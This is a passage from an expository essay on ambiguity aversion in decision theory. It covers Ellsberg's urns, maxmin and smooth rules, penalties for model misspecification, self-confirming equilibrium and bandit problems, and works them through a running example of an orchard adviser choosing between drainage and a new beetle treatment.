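Her best plan is to pay and then bet on black. If the fee were $4, her best plan would be to keep her money and bet on red. So once she hears that the ball is not yellow, she bets on black if she has paid and on red if she hasn't, even though the money is gone and the two bets are the same in both cases. Economics teachers train students not to let money already spent affect their choices in this way. Under Hanany and Klibanoff's approach, she also has to stop considering urns with fewer than 15 black balls if she has paid, but she keeps considering them if she hasn't.

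Siniscalchi points out that even without the fee, the woman's choice between red and black would depend on whether yellow would have won. This is correct, but a prize she now knows she cannot win seems as irrelevant as money she has already spent. Siniscalchi partly shares this unease and gives an example that strengthens it. An urn holds 30 red balls and at most 30 black balls, and the rest are yellow. Someone who learns that the ball is not yellow may have to treat the remaining odds as known if yellow would have paid, and as unknown if it would not. Yet their information is the same in both cases, and ambiguity is supposed to depend on information.

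These results apply to only some of the rules that favour a familiar option. Al-Najjar and Weinstein exempt Bewley's theory, which keeps the sure-thing principle, so an adviser who stays with drainage out of inertia can ignore the objection. One who stays because of the third premise has to choose which of these drawbacks to accept. For public decisions, commitment may be the easiest to accept, since an adviser can publish in advance what result would make her change her recommendation.

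### A habit learned from better-informed opponents

If ambiguity aversion is a mistake, we need to explain why reasonable people make it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that they are misapplying a habit that is sensible outside the laboratory, where the person offering a bet usually knows more about it than the person receiving the offer, just as the seller of a used car usually knows more about it than the buyer.

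Ellsberg's choices are rational if an opponent controls the urn, and ambiguity aversion is a mistake only when nobody can manipulate the odds. Suppose the opponent wants to keep the prize and can fill the urn after hearing the bet. He will put in no black balls against a bet on "black", and no yellow ones against "red or yellow". The chances of winning are then ⅓ for "red", 0 for "black", ⅓ for "red or yellow" and ⅔ for "black or yellow". Anyone who maximises expected utility will choose "red" and "black or yellow", as many of Ellsberg's respondents did.

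Al-Najjar and Weinstein ask what it could mean not to know the "true" probability of an event. They favor the mathematician Émile Borel's answer that the true probability is the one the best-informed people would agree on. If Borel is right, worrying about the true probability makes sense only when someone else is better informed. They also cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who thinks investors are too trusting when the other side knows more and too cautious when both sides are ignorant. A fixed preference for known odds cannot explain that difference.

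Siniscalchi doubts that so many subjects, of different ages and in different countries, are misapplying a habit or suspecting a trick, and mentions experiments designed to rule this out. Later evidence is mixed. Binmore and colleagues took great care to earn their subjects' trust and found little aversion, which fits the habit account. In the two-ball bet, even a hostile experimenter could not have pushed the chance of winning below one half, yet people still valued the unknown urn less. Habit could explain this too, because habits often persist after the reason for them has gone. It is harder to attribute the actuaries' aversion to poor calculation, but they work in insurance, where customers often know more about their own risks than the insurer does.

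The philosopher and economist Klaus Nehring, in another reply to the critique, concedes more than Siniscalchi. He argues that rational choice under ambiguity aims at robustness, which is different from avoiding ambiguity. For instance, someone following maxmin would reject a new treatment with a range of 0.59 to 0.99, but someone who wants a treatment that does acceptably well under every model has little reason to reject it. Nehring argues that robust choices depend on context and may violate the usual consistency conditions. If one insists on those conditions, what remains is ambiguity aversion, which he calls only "semi-rational".

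### Caring about chances

Another defence keeps Savage's axioms and still counts Ellsberg's choices as rational. According to Bradley's *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* (2015), people may care about their chances of getting something as well as about whether they get it. Going from no chance of a prize to a one-in-three chance can be worth more to someone than going from a two-in-three chance to certainty.

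Bradley shrinks the three-colour urn to three balls: one red, and two that are both black, both yellow, or one of each. Suppose a woman thinks these three compositions equally likely. Suppose also that a chance of ⅓ is worth 0.5 to her, a chance of ⅔ is worth 0.8, and certainty is worth 1. (These values are invented, but any with the same diminishing pattern would do.)

| Bet | Chance if two black | Chance if one of each | Chance if two yellow | Average value |
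|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0.50 |
| Black | ⅔ | ⅓ | 0 | 0.43 |
| Red or yellow | ⅓ | ⅔ | 1 | 0.77 |
| Black or yellow | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 0.80 |

She prefers "red" to "black" and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", although she has a single set of probabilities and maximises expected utility over her chances. She does not break the sure-thing principle either. If both balls are yellow, she never had a chance of winning a bet on black, but she did have a chance of winning a bet on red. Losing the two bets is therefore a different outcome for her in each case, so the yellow column no longer has the same payoff for both.

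The formula is a special case of the smooth rule, but Bradley interprets it differently. Klibanoff and colleagues treat the curved function φ as caution about poor information, while Bradley treats it as a measure of how much a person wants each chance. Bradley's interpretation may explain why many people prefer unknown odds when they face losses. Their information is just as poor as when they face gains, but they may value chances of losing differently from chances of winning. The interpretation also gives a different answer to Epstein's challenge to the smooth rule. If people bet directly on which balls are in the urn, their choice of bet does not change the chances they care about, so Bradley thinks they have no reason to be averse to ambiguity.

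The proposal gives up a principle that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built into the theory of risk, that a 30 per cent chance of a good is worth exactly 30 per cent as much as the good itself. Bradley argues that one has to give up that principle, give up Savage's theory, or call Ellsberg's choices irrational. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, class the proposal among attempts to save expected utility by redefining the outcomes. Such redefinitions need some limits, since almost any pattern of choice could be made to count as rational if the outcomes were described in enough detail.

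Caring about chances also offers a partial answer to the coin problem. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, observe that preferences for fairness raise similar questions about consistency over time. A parent with one ticket and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the ticket to either child. After the toss she does not demand another, because the loser has had a fair chance. Few people would call her irrational for counting a chance that has passed. She has a reason to care about that chance, but it is less clear what a person betting on a biased coin gains from having once had an even chance.

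The same doubt applies to the orchard example. A grower wants living trees, and it is hard to see why the chance of saving them should matter to him separately from whether they live. A county adviser is in a different position if she makes one recommendation for a thousand orchards, because a treatment's true success rate is then roughly the share that will survive. Drainage saves about 600. On the two-model beliefs, the beetle treatment saves about 900 with probability 0.6 and about 400 with probability 0.4. If the local cannery would close with fewer than 500 orchards left, she may well choose drainage. That choice would reflect ordinary risk aversion about the number of surviving orchards, which does not require the third premise.

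### Whether maxmin is really cautious

The county example suggests a more general objection to maxmin, which is that a person who fears a bad outcome should give it a low utility and then maximise expected utility. Maxmin is cautious about unknown odds but not about known ones. Suppose a grower's utility is proportional to money, and she can choose between two sprays. The first has a 1 per cent chance of earning $1,000,000 and a 99 per cent chance of losing $5,000. The second earns either $20,000 or nothing, and its chance of success is unknown but lies between 25 and 90 per cent. Their lowest possible expected values are $5,050 and $5,000 respectively, so maxmin selects the spray that almost always loses money over one that never does. If she dislikes losses, her utilities should reflect that, and they would then protect her under either rule.

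It can also be hard to say which uncertainties deserve the special treatment. For example, a laboratory may have already tested a tree for the fungus and sealed the result in an envelope. The adviser might say that the probability of a positive result is either 0 or 1 and that she doesn't know which. If her set includes both models, she will refuse to bet a dollar on either result, even for a prize of a million. And if she extended the worst-case treatment to everything she doesn't know, including whether each orchard will survive, she would judge options only by their worst outcomes.

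A defender of maxmin can partly answer the envelope case, because the adviser's set of models need not include every possibility. Under Ellsberg's rule, with any appreciable confidence weight, she would take the million-dollar bet. To draw the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty, a defender might appeal to objective chances, as Bradley does. An orchard's chance of survival under a given treatment would then be a fact about the world, distinct from the adviser's ignorance of it. Objective chances are easier to accept for repeated trials than for a single case such as whether an explanatory framework is correct.

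### From urns to frameworks

Unlike someone who avoids Ellsberg's Urn I, the adviser who stays with drainage gives up something by her own best estimate. The adviser therefore needs a stronger form of the third premise than most of the people Ellsberg asked, and the double-counting objection applies to her in full.

The objections based on hedging are much weaker here, because people can bet on either colour in an urn, but a new framework usually has no opposite bet. To hedge against the beetle treatment's failure, a grower would need something that works well in just the cases where the treatment works badly, and drainage works 60 per cent of the time regardless. If she tosses a coin to choose between the two, her chance of saving the orchard is between 50 and 75 per cent, so her worst case is worse than with drainage alone. Under maxmin she has no reason to toss the coin, and so no plan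 to abandon after seeing how it lands. She can hedge only when each treatment works if its own account is right and fails if the other is, as in the earlier case of the grower who divided her orchard between the two.

Frameworks also have advocates, which gives an ordinary Bayesian a reason for caution. The people who tell the adviser about the beetles may have chosen what to report, even though the outcomes themselves are not rigged against her. Suppose that, before seeing any results, she thinks the beetle treatment's true success rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. If one team treated ten orchards and saved seven, that result is about 2.3 times as probable under the higher rate, so her best estimate becomes 0.64 and she should recommend the treatment.

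Now suppose five teams each treated ten orchards, and she hears only about the most successful team. Even if the true rate is 0.5, the best of five teams will save seven or more orchards about 61 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 0.7, the best team will usually save more than seven. A best result of exactly seven is therefore about 4.3 times as likely at the lower rate. Her best estimate falls to 0.54, and she should recommend drainage.

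This selection can happen without any dishonesty. Many new ideas get a small early trial, and advisers mostly hear of the ones that went well. Selection can also favor the familiar framework, if growers whose drained orchards died never reported back. In either case, the adviser should correct her best estimate by an amount that depends on how the evidence reached her. If a single team had promised in advance to publish whatever it found, she would have no such correction to make, even if the team had treated only ten orchards. If she still preferred drainage at a best estimate of 0.64, she would need some other reason, such as ambiguity aversion itself.

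## Unknown limits of a new framework

The first premise of Ellsberg's argument is that people know the odds of a familiar framework better than those of a new one. Suppose growers have treated a hundred orchards against the beetles, saved seventy and reported every failure. The premise is then barely true, and even a maxmin adviser would recommend the new treatment. She may still hesitate, because she doesn't know where the beetle account stops working. Advisers have recommended drainage for forty years, and she assumes she would have heard if it failed somewhere.

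### Three doubts

Some of her doubt may be about which model in the beetle framework is right. This doubt is ambiguity, and further trials reduce it. The results from the hundred orchards have already ruled out a success rate of 0.40.

She may also face what Drechsler calls option uncertainty, which means not knowing what the treatment would do even in conditions she can describe well. An overall success rate does little to remove this uncertainty, and the adviser would learn more from watching how the spray acts on the beetles.

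In deriving a bias towards the status quo, Drechsler also assumes that the status quo has no option uncertainty. Drechsler calls this assumption weak, but it is a strong version of the premise at issue here. A grower may know how drained orchards usually fare but have no idea what drainage would do in a spring unlike any before. Her status quo then has option uncertainty too, and the derivation works only with the further assumption that the status quo has less of it than the alternative.

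Finally, she may fear that every model in the beetle framework is wrong. This problem, called misspecification, doesn't arise with Ellsberg's urns. As Formenti points out, someone facing the three-colour urn doesn't know how many balls are black, but she does know that the right answer is on her list of possibilities. An adviser can't be sure of this, because her list of states may leave out something that can happen, which Drechsler calls state space uncertainty. All her models may then be wrong.

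### Inside and outside the tested range

According to a rule from school physics, the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth depends on its length and not on how far it swings. For a pendulum one metre long, the rule gives about two seconds. The true time is 0.2 per cent longer than that if the pendulum starts 10 degrees from the vertical, and 18 per cent longer if it starts at 90 degrees. Any number of tests on swings of up to 10 degrees would reveal an error of at most 0.2 per cent, which gives little indication of the error at 90 degrees.

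The hundred orchards may be like the small swings. Suppose, as before, that they all lay in dry country, and that the beetle treatment works only 20 per cent of the time in wet places. Suppose also that drainage works 60 per cent of the time everywhere. If one orchard in five is in a wet place, the beetle treatment's success rate across the county is

$$0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.60,$$

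the same as for drainage. With more wet orchards than that, drainage is the better single recommendation. Another thousand trials in dry country would narrow the range around 0.70 and tell the adviser nothing about this.

If she suspected that rain in particular limited the new framework, she could recommend the beetle treatment in dry places and drainage in wet ones. A limit she can name gives her no reason to reject the new framework everywhere. Her problem is harder when she suspects a limit but cannot say what it is.

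Trials can mislead in other ways too. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, consider a randomised trial whose participants differ from the population that will get the treatment. Recruiters may also have signed up the friends of early participants, so the results are not independent, or staff may have given the treatment mostly to people who were already doing badly. Spillovers instead make it unclear what the trial was supposed to measure. If beetles fly between farms, a grower's chance of success depends on whether her neighbours also treat, and "the success rate of the treatment" could mean several things.

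More data of the same sort will not fix such errors. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) explains why for automatic control systems, where engineers first estimate a model of a machine and then design a controller from it. If the set of candidate models excludes the true one, the estimate still converges, but to the model that best fits the conditions in which the engineers collected their data. The remaining error may be the kind that most harms the controller's performance. For the adviser, that would mean a beetle model that fits the trial orchards very well but is wrong about the orchards where she most needs it.

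### A penalty for departing from the models

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose a decision rule for someone who has this fear. She starts with a set *Q* of models that she has some substantive reason to use, such as a theory of how the fungus spreads. They call these "structured" models. She then considers every other possible model as well, although she has no particular reason to believe any of them. Each one carries a penalty, *c*(*p*, *q*), for its distance from a structured model *q*, and she counts the distance to the nearest. The value of an option is the lowest total of expected utility and penalty:

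$$V(f) = \min_{p}\left\{EU_p(f) + \min_{q \in Q} c(p,q)\right\}$$

A far-fetched model might predict disaster, but its penalty is so large that it rarely gives the lowest total. A model close to *Q* has a small penalty, so it can lower the value of an option even if it predicts only slightly worse outcomes than *Q* does.

If the penalty is infinite for every model outside *Q*, the rule becomes maxmin. A maxmin adviser is therefore very cautious about which of her models is right but does not worry that all of them are wrong, an attitude Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call misspecification neutrality.

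The most convenient penalty is λ (the Greek letter lambda) times the *relative entropy*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A high λ makes departures expensive, so it represents trust in the models. Suppose the adviser has a single model, in which a treatment succeeds with probability *q*, and let success have a utility of 1 and failure 0. A rival model with success probability *p* then gives the total

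$$p + \lambda\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives the model that makes this total as low as possible:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{-1/\lambda}$$

Her fear therefore multiplies the odds of success by *e*<sup>−1/λ</sup>. Putting this *p* back into the total gives the value of the treatment:

$$V = -\lambda \ln\left(q\,e^{-1/\lambda} + 1 - q\right)$$

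If *q* is 0.70 and λ is 0.5 for the beetle treatment, the odds of success are 7 to 3. Multiplying those odds by *e*<sup>−2</sup>, or about 0.135, lowers the probability of success to 0.24. The penalty for a model that far from 0.70 is about 0.22, and adding it to 0.24 gives the treatment a value of about 0.46.

### The same fear about both frameworks

The table gives the value of each treatment when λ is the same for both.

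| λ | Drainage (*q* = 0.60) | Beetle treatment (*q* = 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| infinite (no fear) | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The beetle treatment has a higher value than drainage in every row, and would at any other λ. The expression inside the logarithm equals 1 − *q*(1 − *e*<sup>−1/λ</sup>), which falls as *q* rises, so a higher *q* always means a higher value. An adviser who says only that all models are wrong gives no reason to prefer drainage.

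Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers people with several structured models. If one event is at least as likely as another under all of a person's models, and she uses a penalty of this type, she will be at least as willing to bet on the first event. When the models differ on which event is more likely, drainage can win. With the original range of 0.40 to 0.90, for example, drainage wins at every λ, but it also wins under maxmin, so ambiguity accounts for the result.

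They also describe a version of the rule that averages over the structured models instead of taking the worst. Suppose the adviser again gives a probability of 0.6 to a success rate of 0.90 and 0.4 to a rate of 0.40. With λ at 1, the beetle treatment is worth 0.62 under this version and drainage 0.48. So she can fear misspecification without taking maxmin's extreme view of ambiguity, and in that case she should recommend the beetle treatment.

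Andrews and colleagues find something similar in statistics when they study how to estimate a quantity with a model that may be wrong, judging estimates by their squared error. If the statistician has no information about how the model might be wrong, the standard estimate, the value that makes the data most probable, is still the best choice in large samples. General distrust of the model makes her less satisfied with this estimate but doesn't give her a better one.

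Making the fear stronger doesn't help the case for drainage either. As λ approaches zero, the values of both treatments approach zero, the utility of a dead orchard, so the difference between them disappears. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if we allow for too many ways a model could be wrong, we may have little of value to say about the decision.

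### Trusting one framework more

Drainage can have the higher value if the adviser trusts the beetle framework less. When λ is 0.5 for the beetle treatment and 5 for drainage, their values are about 0.46 and 0.58. If λ for drainage stays at 5, the beetle treatment has the lower value whenever its λ is below about 0.93.

Setting λ to 0.5 for one treatment and 5 for the other illustrates unequal trust, but the published rule does not allow it, because the rule has one penalty function for all options. In an earlier version of the paper, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues admit that keeping the penalty fixed is "not an innocuous assumption", because a person who adds models to her set may become less afraid that she has missed the right one. λ would then change with the set of models, but it would still be the same for both treatments.

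Their general formula can produce the same numbers in another way, because the penalty need not be a simple multiple of relative entropy. Let *R* stand for relative entropy, and let *p*<sub>D</sub> and *q*<sub>D</sub> be what two models imply about drainage alone. The adviser could use the penalty

$$c(p,q) = 0.5\,R(p\,\|\,q) + 4.5\,R(p_D\,\|\,q_D).$$

This single penalty applies to all options, but it is ten times as large for a change to drainage's success rate as for a change that affects only the beetle treatment. If the two treatments succeed independently of each other in her model, drainage is worth 0.58 and the beetle treatment 0.46, as before.

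Andrews and colleagues develop a related idea, in which a researcher fully trusts some implications of a model and doubts the rest. An adviser who reasoned this way might treat the 0.60 for drainage as certain and apply a penalty with a single λ to everything else. She would recommend the beetle treatment only if λ were above about 1.15.

So unequal trust is coherent, but the formula doesn't justify it. If the adviser chooses a low λ for beetles because she is uneasy about them, she has only restated her preference for drainage in symbols. She needs some evidence that the new framework is more likely to fail where she plans to use it.

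Under these rules, unlike maxmin, the size of the stake also matters. Suppose the adviser with the two-part penalty is choosing a treatment for a plot worth a tenth as much as the whole orchard. The beetle treatment is worth 0.068 and drainage 0.060, so she recommends the beetle treatment for the plot, though she would recommend drainage for the orchard. She can lose only a tenth as much from a bad model, while the penalty for believing it is unchanged. To allow such choices, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues had to weaken certainty-independence, the axiom under which selling part of an orchard at a fixed price should not affect the treatment of the rest. They prove that anyone who keeps that axiom must follow maxmin.

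### Experiments on the layers of uncertainty

Some people will pay to avoid possible misspecification, at least in a laboratory. *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, by Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, reports another part of the card-deck experiment with 125 students and 84 actuaries. In the bets with unknown odds described earlier, the deck came from a pile with only two kinds of deck, such as all red and all black. In the new bets, subjects knew that these two kinds made up at least half of the pile, but the rest might include decks of any other composition.

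For bets with an expected payoff of €10, the students gave up 84 cents on average to avoid not knowing how likely each of the two decks was. They gave up another 53 cents to avoid the possibility of other decks. The actuaries gave up about 13 per cent of the expected payoff to avoid both, compared with 10.5 per cent for the students.

People might dislike the possible extra decks only because they have just seen a simpler bet. To check this, the experimenters ran an online version with 740 students in three groups, each shown only one of the three types of two-stage bet. The group with possible extra decks still valued its bets least, and the combined effect was 11.2 per cent.

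It is less clear that these students feared misspecification. When the named decks are all red and all black, an extra deck can't offer worse odds than the worse of those two. When the named decks are 25 and 75 per cent red, an extra deck can be worse than either. If the students feared bad odds from an extra deck, they should have paid more in the second case. They paid 50 cents in the first and 37 cents in the second, and the second figure was only weakly significant.

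Complexity may explain part of the result, since the extra decks give people more possibilities to think about. Aydogan, Berger and Théroude (*More Ambiguous or More Complex?*, 2023) measure complexity partly by the number of models a person has to consider, and conclude that it affects choices separately from ambiguity. But difficulty with the arithmetic cannot fully explain the result, because on average neither the actuaries nor the online students minded two-stage bets with known odds, while both groups disliked the possible extra decks. Similarly, Berger and Bosetti (*Ellsberg Re-revisited*, 2016) found that most students and policy makers combined two stages of simple probabilities correctly when the probabilities were objective, but not when they were subjective.

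The experiment also tests this fear only in a mild form, because subjects knew that every deck contained only red and black cards and that the two named kinds made up at least half of the pile. The adviser has no such assurance about beetles. The results show that some people dislike an incomplete list of models, but not how much anyone should give up to avoid one.

### Limits that long use can hide

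The adviser's trust in the drainage explanation depends on assuming that forty years of use would have exposed its limits, but those years would have exposed only the limits that growers ran into. The records cover several thousand orchards, but all the orchards in a county share the same weather, so she has only forty observations, one for each year, of anything that depends on the weather.

Suppose drainage fails in any summer above a certain temperature, and no summer in forty years of records has been that hot. If every year has the same independent chance of such a summer, that chance could still be as high as 7 per cent by the usual 95 per cent standard. At that rate, at least one such summer in the next ten years is about as likely as not. Records from another ten thousand orchards would not lower the 7 per cent limit if they covered the same forty summers.

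The framework may also have limited which cases were recorded. Advisers who blame wet soil will mostly recommend drains for wet land, so the 0.60 may describe only wet orchards. If the disease reaches dry hillsides, that figure may not apply there, however precise it is. Ellsberg's caveat about self-deceptive confidence applies here, even though the cases were counted correctly.

A new framework's record can be shorter than a familiar one's but better at revealing limits. Suppose a treatment always fails in half of a region's valleys. A thousand trials in one randomly chosen valley have an even chance of missing this completely. Ten trials, each in a different randomly chosen valley, have about one chance in a thousand of missing it. Yet by the usual measures, a treatment with only those ten trials would be much more ambiguous than one with a thousand, because ten trials leave a wide range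 for the success rate.

A familiar framework can also be nearly right and still mislead people about causes. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives the example of a woman learning whether to blame herself or her circumstances for what she observes. Her model allows for a penalty where there is really a small reward. However small this error is, it can change which explanation she comes to believe in the long run, even though the set of best-fitting explanations stays the same. Growers who learn from a slightly wrong account of soil could likewise settle on the wrong cause of the disease. Drainage might keep working 60 per cent of the time, but they would look for its limits in the wrong places.

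If the adviser finds that the drainage records are narrow, she should trust drainage less too. With λ at 0.5 for the beetle treatment, drainage ranks higher only if its own λ is above about 0.91. She might justify a difference that large if next year's orchards resemble those in the drainage records and differ from those in the beetle trials. If neither framework has been tested in next year's conditions, she has no obvious reason to distrust one more than the other, and the beetle treatment ranks higher when she trusts them equally.

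## Untried options and missing evidence

The adviser's recommendation, based on the evidence she happened to have, also affects what evidence she will have next year. If every grower in the county drains, she will learn more about drainage, but her evidence about beetles will still come from only ten treated orchards. She chose drainage partly because its odds were better known, and each further year of draining widens the difference in how well the two options are known.

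*Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) opens with an Italian proverb warning that travellers who leave a familiar road know what they are giving up but not what lies ahead. The paper proves a version of this warning. Even after unlimited experience, people may never learn the odds of the options they avoid, and greater ambiguity aversion can add to the ways they get stuck with familiar options but never reduce them.

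### Beliefs that experience cannot correct

Battigalli and colleagues imagine a large population of people who meet at random to play each round of a game. A player will almost certainly never meet the same opponent again, so she has no reason to influence his later behaviour and does what is best for her in the current round. After each round she observes something about the result, perhaps only her own payoff. If the population's habits are stable, she eventually learns how often each result follows from the strategy she uses.

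A *self-confirming equilibrium* is a stable pattern of play in which every strategy in use meets two conditions:

1. It is the best strategy for the person using it, given her beliefs.
2. Her beliefs give weight only to models that correctly predict what she observes when she uses it.

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, each player chooses the best reply to what the others actually do. A self-confirming equilibrium allows a player to be wrong about anything her own strategy never reveals. Pierpaolo Battigalli proposed the idea in his undergraduate thesis in 1987, and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine developed it independently in 1993. They assumed that people maximise expected utility. The 2015 paper allows people to follow the smooth rule instead, with maxmin as the extreme case.

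### A game with rising stakes

In the main example, the first player can stay out, play a low-stakes game or play a high-stakes game. In both games, she and a second player each pick heads or tails, and she does better if they match. Whatever she gains he loses, so he wants them to differ. Staying out gives her 1 + ε, where ε is between 0 and 0.5 (0.25 in the table). All payoffs are utilities.

| First player's choice | Second player picks heads | Second player picks tails |
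|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Low stakes, heads | 2 | 1 |
| Low stakes, tails | 1 | 2 |
| High stakes, heads | 4 | 0 |
| High stakes, tails | 0 | 4 |

Suppose first that no player is averse to ambiguity, and that some first players always choose the low-stakes game. If their opponents picked heads more often than tails, these players would learn this and all pick heads, and the opponents would then do better with tails. Play can stabilize only when both sides are evenly split between heads and tails, and the low-stakes game then has an average payoff of 1.5.

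These players have never tried the high-stakes game and may believe anything about it. But if a player assigns probability *m* to heads in that game, picking heads is worth 4*m* to her and picking tails is worth 4(1 − *m*). Whatever *m* is, the better of the two is worth at least 2, so she leaves the low-stakes game. Nobody stays out either, since by the same reasoning even the low-stakes game is worth at least 1.5. All the first players end up in the high-stakes game, where they earn 2 on average.

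Now suppose that a player in the low-stakes game dislikes ambiguity. She knows that her game pays 1.5. As for the high-stakes game, she thinks it equally likely that all the opponents there pick heads and that all of them pick tails. Nothing she has seen contradicts this. Whichever side she picked, the game would then be worth 4 under one model and 0 under the other. With the exponential version of the smooth rule, its value to her is

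$$-\frac{1}{a}\ln\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-4a} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where *a* again measures ambiguity aversion. This is 2 when *a* is close to zero and falls below 1.5 once *a* exceeds about 0.26. From then on she can stay in the low-stakes game for good.

Someone who stays out learns nothing about either game. If she holds the same kind of belief about both, the low-stakes game is worth less to her than 1.25 once *a* exceeds about 2.4, and the high-stakes game is worth less still. A maxmin player values the two games at 1 and 0, so she stays out however small ε is, and earns 1.25 when she could earn 2.

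Battigalli and colleagues extend the example to any number of games with rising stakes. As aversion grows, people can also settle on the lower-stakes games, which become equilibria one after another, and finally on staying out. The high-stakes outcome also remains an equilibrium at every level of aversion, because people who already play that game know what it pays.

The thresholds also depend on how extreme the player's beliefs are. If she thought that either a quarter or three quarters of her opponents in the high-stakes game picked heads, *a* would have to exceed about 1.2 to keep her in the low-stakes game. Pozzi (2025), in *Certainty Crises, Ambiguity Aversion and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, finds that people become more likely to stay with past behaviour when they start to take more extreme models seriously, though their evidence is the same. This holds even if their ambiguity aversion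 is mild. In Pozzi's application, a contracting game, this kind of doubt can shut down a market.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The general theorem is that if people become more ambiguity averse, every self-confirming equilibrium they had before is still one. The proof is short. Let *s*\* be the strategy a person uses and *s* one she has not tried. Let *V*<sub>1</sub> be her valuation before she becomes more averse and *V*<sub>2</sub> her valuation afterwards, with the same beliefs. Then

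$$V_2(s^*) = V_1(s^*) \ge V_1(s) \ge V_2(s).$$

The equality holds because she has learned the average payoff of *s*\*, so her attitude to ambiguity no longer affects its value. The first inequality holds because *s*\* was her best choice before. The second holds because more aversion can only lower the value of an option whose odds she does not know.

The equality holds only if people observe their own payoffs. If the first player never finds out what she has won, the low-stakes game stays ambiguous however long she plays it. A maxmin player can then only stay out, which someone indifferent to ambiguity would never do. The theorem fails because more aversion has removed equilibria. Similarly, a county that has drained its orchards for forty years without recording which trees survived does not know the odds that its familiar practice works.

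The effect of ambiguity aversion disappears if people observe their payoffs and what they learn does not depend on what they choose. For example, an investor can follow the price of a share she doesn't own, and so learn as much about it as its owners do. Battigalli and colleagues prove that under these conditions every self-confirming equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, whatever people's attitudes to ambiguity.

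Battigalli applies the theorem to governments in an article from Bocconi University. Policy makers learn the risks of the policies they use but not those of the alternatives, so he expects them to favor existing policies if they, or the voters they depend on, are ambiguity averse. This plausibly follows from the theory, but he offers no data on governments. The assumption that policy makers don't learn about alternatives also fits some policies better than others. A finance ministry can watch what happens when another country introduces a tax, though it may doubt that the result would be the same at home.

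Pessimism alone can keep an adviser recommending drainage permanently in the orchard, but it can't keep a player on one choice in the matching game, because a player who is pessimistic about heads must be optimistic about tails. An adviser who doesn't mind ambiguity but believes that the beetle treatment works only 55 per cent of the time will recommend drainage every year, and nothing she sees in drained orchards will correct her. Ambiguity aversion therefore adds no new long-run outcome in the orchard, but it changes which advisers never switch, since an ambiguity-averse adviser may stay with drainage even if her best estimate for the beetle treatment is 0.70. *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019) likewise identifies conditions under which attitudes to ambiguity have no effect on which actions can be self-confirming, though they may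 still affect how people arrive at them.

A player in the matching game could also avoid the ambiguity by letting a coin choose between heads and tails in the high-stakes game, since her expected payoff would then be 2 whatever her opponents do. Battigalli and colleagues find that if people can irrevocably delegate their choices to such devices, and observe their payoffs, ambiguity aversion no longer affects the set of equilibria. But once the coin has landed, an ambiguity-averse player may not want to follow it, as with the bet on a biased coin.

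Battigalli, Catonini and colleagues (2018) show in *Ambiguity Attitudes and Self-Confirming Equilibrium in Sequential Games* that the theorem does not hold in general for games in which people move several times. A more ambiguity-averse player may expect to behave differently later, which can make leaving her current strategy more attractive. The theorem still holds if nobody moves more than once in any play of the game.

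### If every model may be wrong

The players in the 2015 paper never fear that all their models are wrong. Formenti adds this fear through a penalty rule like that of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, and finds that more fear can lead players to abandon what they know.

In one of Formenti's examples, a player's current option pays 1 if her opponent goes left and 0 if he goes right. Another option pays 0.5 whatever he does. Every opponent has always gone left, and she has seen them do it, so her option has always paid 1. She still fears that her model is wrong. If *p* is the chance of left in some other model, the penalty for considering that model is λ(1 − *p*)², and her current option is worth

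$$\min_p\left\{p + \lambda(1-p)^2\right\}.$$

With λ at 1, the minimum is 0.75, so she stays. With λ at 0.4, which represents greater fear, the minimum is 0.4, so she moves to the option that gives 0.5 for certain.

Long experience had removed the decision-maker's ambiguity about the current option, but she still feared that the future would be different. The growth theorem holds again if people observe their payoffs and, when judging an action, dismiss every alternative model that predicts different observations from that action. Formenti acknowledges that such people behave as if they no longer feared misspecification. So a growing fear of unknown limits favours the familiar option only if people exempt that option from the fear.

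### Whether patience breaks the trap

The players in these games care only about the current round. An adviser who will treat a hundred more orchards has reason to try a treatment that looks worse today, because she can use what she learns on the rest. Statisticians call this a *bandit problem*, after the slot machine. A gambler facing two machines learns about each one only by playing it, and must decide how much money to spend on finding out.

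Suppose the adviser has two models of the beetle treatment, with success rates of 0.90 and 0.40. She could treat ten of the hundred orchards first, then treat the other ninety if at least eight survive and drain them otherwise. On average, this plan saves about 88 orchards if the true rate is 0.90 and about 58 if it is 0.40. Draining all hundred saves 60, so she risks about 2 orchards for a possible gain of 28. If she does not mind ambiguity, she should run the trial as long as she gives the 0.90 model a probability above 0.07, even if that makes her best estimate of the treatment's success rate as low as 0.44.

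Even this patient adviser can fall into the trap. If the true rate is 0.90, there is a 7 per cent chance that fewer than eight of the ten orchards will survive, in which case she will return to drainage and never discover her mistake.

De Lara (2017), in *Rationally Biased Learning*, proves that something similar happens under the best possible strategy. A walker can cross some grass that may hide a snake or take a long detour. He learns whether there was a snake only if he crosses. He has a single set of probabilities, updates them correctly and cares about the future. Under his best strategy, he may keep crossing forever, but once he takes the detour he never crosses again. If he starts by crossing, he stops only after meeting a snake. If snakes are rare, he will by then overestimate how common they are, and he never gets the evidence that would correct him. Stopping is therefore no sign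 that a person dislikes ambiguity.

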